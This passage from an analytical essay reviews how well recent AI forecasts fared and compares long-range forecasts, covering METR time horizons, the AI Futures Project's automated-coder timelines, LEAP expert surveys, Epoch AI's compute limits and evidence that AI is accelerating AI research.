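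Kurzweil scored his own predictions two to three times as high as the volunteers did, so self-graded results call for caution. The AI Futures Project also graded itself, but it doesn't seem to have been similarly generous. In February it chose the least flattering of its averages, reported its errors and published a spreadsheet of every quantitative prediction. But it still chose which measures to include and how to combine them, and decided what the starting values had been. Scores from outside graders who fixed these choices before seeing the results would be more convincing.

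### Two scorecards from later in 2026

Todd's October 2026 review covers 18 months of forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, the public, company leaders and Todd himself. The first row of the table uses the median forecast from Murphy and colleagues' expert panel.

| Measure | Forecast made in 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| METR time horizon at 80% reliability | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
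| Share of work that AI assists | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Economic growth and employment | No large effect yet | No large effect yet |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, and AI experts underestimated it somewhat less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd suggests readers would have done well to expect whatever the leaders promised in six months to take six to 18 months.

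Todd's benchmark forecasts were higher than most, but still too low. He expected 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026, but AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025. One of his mistakes was to think of progress in percentage points. Benchmark scores usually follow an S-shaped curve, so near the bottom, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much improvement as going from 10% to 20%. Forecasts that add the same number of points each year soon fall behind. Todd also assumed that progress, which had sped up in 2024, would partly return to its older, slower rate. That is often a sensible assumption, but the faster trend continued.

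Murphy and colleagues also asked for longer-range forecasts, and the average expert gave a 28% chance that a "slow progress" scenario would best describe AI in 2030. In this scenario, AI rarely finds new and workable solutions to hard problems, and real scientific breakthroughs remain almost entirely human. AI had already gone beyond this in mathematics by the end of 2026. But the scenario also covers robots, novels and holiday planning, and the panel will not decide whether it fits best until December 2030.

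In January 2026, the blog Planned Obsolescence published two predictions in each of five areas. It gave AI about an 80% chance of completing one task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of completing a harder one. If those probabilities were right, AI should complete about five of the ten tasks. By mid-August it had completed three, by the blogger's count: finishing a Pokémon game, making a simple visual novel and solving the hardest problem of the 2026 mathematical olympiad. A fourth, writing a paper good enough for a top mathematics journal, was arguable, because AI had proved suitable theorems but might not have been able to explain them well enough.

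The blogger concluded that AI was reaching milestones 30 to 50% faster than predicted, but the number of successes gives weaker support for this. About 60% of the forecast period had passed, so a steady pace would have produced three successes, and AI had three or four. Most of the impression of speed comes from mathematics.

### Whether capability is easier to forecast than social effect

Epoch AI's analysis suggests that forecasters predict benchmark scores fairly well and real-world effects less well. *What 2026 Looks Like* fits this pattern, since its technical predictions were good and its political ones were poor. The three science fiction writers that Arb scored fit it too. In the August check of *AI 2027*, the largest error was about how much the public would worry about AI. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has made the related point that models become more impressive as fast as the optimists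 expect, but more useful only as fast as the sceptics expect.

Revenue is a counterexample. It measures what people pay for AI, and it grew faster than even AI Digest's optimistic readers expected. *AI 2027* projected that its leading company would have annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

These errors are hard to compare by size, because a benchmark score can't go above 100% and revenue has no such limit, but they can be compared by how early each forecast was reached. If revenue grew at a steady rate during 2025, it passed the forecast of $16 billion around the end of July, five months early. If the Cybench score rose steadily from 35% to 82%, it passed the forecast of 62% at about the same time. The two errors were therefore about equal in time, although the revenue forecast looks much worse in the table.

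Public concern about technology fell short of the forecast level of 2%. At its 2025 rate of increase, it would reach that level two years late if it grows by a constant percentage each year, or six years late if it grows by a constant amount.

Unlike public concern, revenue and benchmark scores were rising fast, and forecasters had recent figures to extend. This is similar to the earlier finding that fast improvement in costs kept errors in dates small. Forecasters can still underestimate how steep a trend is, as most did with revenue, but the trend limits how early or late they can be.

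Capabilities without such a trend have also been hard to forecast. No data series indicated the year AI would solve a famous open problem or give a novice useful help with a biological weapon, and forecasters underestimated both. They did better on economic growth and employment, even though these are social effects, because they could safely predict no large change yet.

Forecasters also have trouble predicting which capabilities AI will gain first. In January 2026 the blog Planned Obsolescence gave AI an 80% chance of organizing a child's birthday party by the end of the year, and a 20% chance of writing a paper for a top mathematics journal. By August AI had proved dozens of theorems, but the blogger had not found a documented case of it organizing a child's birthday party.

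## How today's long-range AI forecasts compare with past ones

Some forecasters expect AI to take over most AI research in 2027, while others expect it to change the economy slowly over several decades. Many of the predicted dates are now too close to count as long-range by the ten-year standard. Those that still count are the forecasts about 2040, the predictions of slow adoption, and the later ends of some forecasters' probability ranges. But forecasters who predict nearer dates face the same choices as Kurzweil and Moravec did, such as which trend to extend and how far it must go before AI reaches the predicted milestone.

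### When AI could take over programming

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, updated its forecasts for an automated coder. That is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. Lifland and colleagues each forecast separately.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
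| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasters used the same model with different settings, then adjusted the results using their own judgement. Lifland moved his dates later, partly because the model may contain unnoticed mistakes. In Carbone's 1983 study, experts who adjusted statistical forecasts made them worse, but the AI forecasters' model is new and has many guessed inputs, so it probably needs more correction than an ordinary statistical forecast.

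The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August it was November 2027. His expected wait fell from about four years to 15 months in less than eight months. The Japanese experts who forecast a way to stop cancer spreading instead kept moving their date later, so that it stayed 15 to 20 years away for three decades. Anyone who scores Kokotajlo's forecasts later should score every version, because one of so many dates is likely to look accurate.

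In November Lifland and colleagues moved their forecast dates earlier again. They now expect a harder milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, in 2027. This milestone is reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. In August Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

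They support the new dates with several calculations, which put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028. One extrapolates the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its ability to choose promising experiments. Another extrapolates Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI carries out. Most of the calculations depend on data from Anthropic or on METR's recent assessment of the company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If those figures are too high, most of the dates are too early, and averaging them won't correct the error. The group also published in a hurry and warned that its modeling might contain errors.

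### The simple model step by step

The August update includes a model simple enough to work by hand. It starts from the coding speed-up, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. A speed-up of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the model subtracts one and assumes that the remainder doubles at regular intervals:

wait = doubling time × log₂((final speed-up − 1) ÷ (present speed-up − 1))

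Kokotajlo's median settings are a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months and a final speed-up of 20 for the automated coder. The doubling time applies to the speed-up minus 1, which has to grow from 1 to 19, or about 4.2 doublings. The speed-up reaches 3 after five months, 5 after ten, 9 after fifteen, 17 after twenty and 20 after about 21 months, in May 2028.

| Present speed-up | Doubling time | Doublings | Wait from August 2026 | Automated coder |
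|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 4.2 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 6.6 | 33 months | May 2029 |
| 2 | 8 months | 4.2 | 34 months | June 2029 |
| 1.2 | 8 months | 6.6 | 53 months | January 2031 |
| 4 | 3.5 months | 2.7 | 9 months | May 2027 |

Starting from a speed-up of 1.2 instead of 2 delays the automated coder by a year, and so does a doubling time of eight months instead of five. The final speed-up matters less. Using the full AI Futures model's median of 32 would delay the automated coder by less than four months.

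Both sensitive inputs are hard to measure. An experiment by METR found speed-ups of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought these figures were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic employees surveyed in April 2026 reported an average speed-up of 4 times. Kokotajlo's figure of 2 lies between these results. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied on a staff survey and found that the survey provided little evidence about risk. METR objected to the sample size, the coarse questions and their framing, and noted that people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such surveys.

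The doubling time also comes partly from Anthropic's surveys. The reported speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the amount above 1 doubled about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthen this to 3.5 months because one new model was unusually far above the trend, and Kokotajlo raises it to five out of respect for colleagues who think progress is slower. They argue that exaggeration by employees would not affect the doubling time much unless the exaggeration had grown. That seems right. If employees had always reported the square of their true speed-up, the true figure would have risen from 1.12 to 2, and the amount above 1 would have doubled every 2.3 months. But employees may well have become more enthusiastic as the models improved.

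The forecast also covers almost two years but is based on only a few surveys spanning less than a year, so an error in the estimated trend could matter a great deal, as it did in the cost forecasts.

The trend has not slowed since. Anthropic employees now informally report a roughly 12-fold speed-up, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). If that figure is comparable with the fourfold speed-up they reported in April, the remainder has doubled every three to four months, faster than Kokotajlo assumed.

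### Extending METR's time horizon

The original AI Futures model relied on METR's time horizon, which measures the length of task an AI can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and records how long they take. It then gives AI systems the same tasks and fits a curve to their successes and failures:

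chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the AI's 50% time horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and *k* is how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. If *k* is 1, the AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as *h*.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, which AI systems usually finish several times faster. The even chance of success is an average across such tasks, and the odds vary from task to task. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

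Horizons have grown roughly exponentially since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that they had doubled every 196 days over the whole period and every 131 days since 2023. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of about five hours. The table extends both trends from that point, counting a working month as 167 hours and a working year as 2,000.

| 50% time horizon | Doubling every 196 days | Doubling every 131 days |
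|---|---|---|
| One working month | August 2028 | September 2027 |
| One working year | July 2030 | December 2028 |

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, tried this kind of extrapolation in January 2026. She forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, a little above the long-run trend. A few weeks later, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that her forecast was much too low. She also warned that the new estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's collection had few tasks that long. METR says its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that collection.

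*METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, puts recent growth at ten times a year, or a doubling every 110 days. It also gives a reason to expect a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Companies have rapidly increased the computing power they use for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success, but they can't keep increasing it so quickly once it takes up a large share of their total. Like Intel's warning about heat, this warning is useful because it includes both a cause and a rough date.

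### How much the time horizon measures

ErnestScribbler (2026) checked METR's estimates in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete tasks, including their failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less certain, and one plausible error could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. If horizons double every 131 days, that error would shift a forecast by only about five months.

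The more serious problem is that equal steps in human time may not be equally hard for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take half an hour. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. Some of the fast growth after 2023 may have come from models crossing this easier range. But growth did not slow afterwards. The horizon more than doubled between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Opus 4.5 in November.

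The type of task matters even more. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks whose results are cheap and easy to check than on METR's collection of tasks. On tasks picked at random inside AI companies, horizons seem to be only a third to a half as long as on METR's. A factor of 20 is more than four doublings, or about a year and a half of progress, so a forecaster who predicts a one-month horizon by a certain date has to specify the kind of work.

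METR has tried to cover more kinds of work. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, AI models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. The same month, Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

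These results suggest that it is risky to infer from an AI's long time horizon that it can replace a researcher. Solar forecasters faced a similar gap between the price of a module and how much solar power people would use. Research also depends on judgement about which problem to work on, and progress on coding tasks may not improve that judgement.

The AI Futures Project has also become more doubtful about the measure. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that the group once called it the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI. By August 2026 the group preferred the coding speed-up, because nobody knew what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

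The forecast also depends on whether each doubling takes less time than the last. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and an automated coder is ten doublings away. The wait is 40 months if every doubling takes four months, 26 months if each takes 10% less time than the one before, and 64 months if each takes 10% more. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) says this kind of assumption could move the AI Futures Project's date for an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The note's own model has eight adjustable inputs instead of 33 and predicts AI will do 99% of AI research and development by about 2032.

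### What experts expect by 2030 and 2040

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) bases its forecasts on expert judgement. It gave AI a 20% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2030. Its median member expects AI to matter about as much by 2040 as electricity or the car did in the twentieth century.

The panel's more precise forecasts are easier to compare with older ones. At the end of 2025, the median expert expected AI to solve 14% of the hard problems on a programming benchmark in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The experts were again too cautious. However, the set contained only 15 problems, and a reader pointed out that the four best earlier models had together solved three of them, while GPT-5.2 solved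 five. A gain of two problems is weak evidence that AI made five years' progress in a few weeks.

The same survey asked what share of new employees at 15 large technology companies would have a year or less of experience. The experts expected the share to stay near its current 7% until 2040, while superforecasters expected it to reach 10% by then. Both groups forecast little change, which often works well for slow-moving subjects, but this share was 15% as recently as 2023. It is also odd to expect AI to matter as much as electricity but barely change the hiring of beginners.

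The experts expected very large data centers to have a total capacity of 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024, which is growth of about 17% a year. Their forecast falls within the International Energy Agency's range of 62 to 108 gigawatts. Past forecasts of physical technology suggest that delays are likely. Data center owners need land, grid connections and a great deal of money, and better algorithms don't help them get these faster.

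### Power, chips and data

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) estimated how large a training run companies could carry out by the end of the decade, given limits on electric power, chip production, training data, and the time signals take to pass between chips. Its central estimate was about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, roughly 10,000 times as many as were used to train GPT-4.

Power was the tightest limit, allowing between 2 × 10²⁸ and 2 × 10³⁰ operations. Epoch found that the largest training runs were growing about fourfold a year. At that pace they would cross this hundredfold range in 3.3 years, so the date at which power stops the growth is much less uncertain than the limit itself. Physical limits help most in forecasting a fast trend that could reach them before the target date, which is how Epoch uses them.

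A forecast of computing power covers only how much of it companies could use, not what the resulting AI could do or whether investors would keep paying for it. In a 2025 report on AI in 2030, Epoch also predicted capabilities. If trends continued, it expected AI by 2030 to turn a scientist's description into complex software and to help mathematicians turn a sketch of a proof into one a computer can check.

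### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists then at Princeton, expect much slower change. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025, the same month as *AI 2027*, they argue that the economic transformation will take decades, because people first have to turn a new method into reliable products and then rearrange their work around them. Their examples of normal technologies include electricity and the internet, so they don't mean that AI is unimportant.

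Electricity is Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example. Factories gained little from electric motors until about forty years after the first power stations opened. At first, owners replaced the steam engine and left everything else in place. They gained much more once they gave each machine its own motor, redesigned the building and retrained the workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread even more slowly where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, because of regulation and the need for testing.

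The record of older forecasts gives this view some support, because forecasters have often been right about what would become possible but expected people to use it sooner than they did. AI's effects so far also fit this view. Todd found no large effect on overall growth or employment, despite AI companies' fast-growing revenue. Newsroom America reports that Kapoor was not surprised by the models' poor results on METR's open-ended tasks.

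But the essay is hard to score because "decades" sets no deadline, much like Vannevar Bush's "many years" for the intercontinental missile. One of its more testable predictions is that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting world events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Electricity may also be a poor guide to AI adoption, because AI might help with its own adoption, whereas a motor could not help a factory owner redesign the factory.

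The two camps agree on more than their forecast dates suggest. In November 2025 members of the AI Futures Project joined Narayanan and Kapoor in writing *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until it could do nearly everything people can, and would then stop being one. They mainly disagree about how soon anyone will build such an AI, a question that evidence of slow adoption today can't settle.

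### Strengths and weaknesses by past standards

The table compares the five forecasts on features that mattered in older ones.

| Feature | AI Futures Project | METR's trend, extended | LEAP | Epoch AI to 2030 | *AI as Normal Technology* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Informational | Informational | Both | Physical inputs, informational results | Mostly social |
| Data series | Under a year for coding speed-up | Since 2019 | Depends on the question | More than a decade of training runs | Historical cases |
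| Method | Trend plus judgement | Trend | Judgement | Trend plus physical limits | Judgement |
| End point | Defined, but hard to observe | A number whose meaning people dispute | Precise | Precise for computing power | Vague |
| Main known limit | Computing power for experiments | Too few long tasks | Depends on the question | Electric power | Speed of organizations and regulators |
| Capability or adoption | Capability | Capability | Both | Mainly capability | Mainly adoption |
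| Checks on past errors | Frequent, by the group itself | Frequent, partly by outsiders | Regular, by the organizers | Some | Few dated claims to check |

Today's best forecasts have clear advantages over Simon and Newell's. Forecasters now have several measured rates of progress in AI, which nobody had in 1957. They also give probabilities and learn from their mistakes within months, which the older forecasters in Muehlhauser's review rarely did. Because AI is an informational technology that is improving rapidly, a forecaster who misjudges how far it has to go may be off by only a year or two.

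That advantage applies only to goals that follow the trend. Automatic translation, which the RAND panel expected far too early, did not follow it, and the open-ended tasks in METR's update may not either. The near dates are reasonable if AI gets better at choosing research problems as it gets better at coding. Otherwise, ten more doublings in the length of coding tasks may not produce a superhuman researcher.

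METR's data also have weaknesses. The series starts in 2019, so it is short compared with those in the cost studies, and its most recent part affects the forecast dates most. People may pay attention to METR's chart because its line rises so steeply, which would be a selection bias like the one in Farmer and Lafond's data. The tests also keep running out of difficult tasks, so METR has to add new ones, which makes it harder to compare an AI from 2026 with one from 2020.

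Some people will also disagree about when an automated coder has arrived. A company is unlikely to show outsiders a real choice between its engineers and its AI, so someone will have to judge which it would rather lose. The AI Futures Project could prevent a later argument by naming the judges now, as Metaculus did for its question about nuclear reactions.

### Whether AI can speed up its own progress

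Supporters of early dates for advanced AI respond to comparisons with Kurzweil by pointing to a cause of acceleration, which he mostly inferred from the shape of a curve. They argue that if AI does AI research, each improvement helps produce the next, and progress can speed up without more human researchers.

The strongest evidence so far is METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress has roughly doubled, with AI now the main cause. METR's team spent 11 weeks examining the company. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and that it saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

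Cotra explains why doubling overall progress would require a much larger speed-up of the researchers. Progress comes both from more computing power and from better software. Suppose each contributes half. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. If software contributes two thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments, so Cotra uses a simple rule:

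rate of software progress ∝ √(research labor × computing power for experiments)

By this rule, doubling the rate with the same computing power takes four times the labor, and tripling it takes nine times. Discoveries also get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra therefore guesses that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. Employees report a similar figure, 12 times, though both figures are rough.

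There are good reasons to doubt that the evidence is this strong. Lorica notes that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR also says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The removed material includes the analysis of possible bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), so outsiders can't check the finding that matters most for what happens next.

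Mowshowitz still thinks the result is plausible and wonders why it surprised so many people. Anthropic's unreleased models make it harder to believe that progress jumped once, with the model Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace, an explanation that public models alone could support.

The mechanism isn't entirely new either. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, and Albright described a similar cycle in which cheaper computing led to more experiments. Yet chips improved at a roughly steady exponential rate, and that took more and more work. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the number of transistors on a chip had come to take 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

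Design software helped those researchers but did not replace them, so the amount of research still depended on how many people companies could hire. AI that did the whole job would remove that limit. Progress would then accelerate only if the amount of research grew faster than the difficulty of the problems. Suppose AI software doubles in quality in six months, and each doubling in quality doubles the amount of research AI can do. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the second will take 4.5 months, and each later one will be 25% shorter than the last. In theory, every later doubling would happen within two years of the start. If each doubling instead takes 2.5 times as much work as the one before, each will take 25% longer and progress will slow down.

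Nobody has measured this ratio well enough to choose between the two cases. METR's findings are some evidence for the first case, at least at one company and for now. But the researchers' need for computing power could become more important as AI takes over their other work. Today's forecasters who expect acceleration have a better argument than Kurzweil had, but their dates are just as sensitive to how much the curve bends.

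### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if AI progressed as fast as is technically feasible. Before that, some members had assumed this and others had not thought much about it. In its November forecasts, the group similarly assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, although it strongly recommends one. If companies or governments follow that advice and no superhuman researcher arrives in 2027, that won't show that the forecasts were wrong.

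John Mearsheimer's prediction of war in Europe had the same problem, because it applied only if NATO dissolved. Conditions like these are reasonable and show which part of a forecast depends on engineering and which on politics, but they also make forecasts harder to compare. LEAP's experts usually estimate what will actually happen, so their answers should already allow for regulation, lawsuits and investors losing interest.

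To turn a forecast that assumes no slowdown into an unconditional one, a reader has to estimate the chance of a slowdown. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of some milestone by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down, and the reader sees a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to push it past that date. The unconditional chance is then 75% of 60%, or 45%, so the two forecasts can differ by 15 percentage points and still reflect the same view of the technology.
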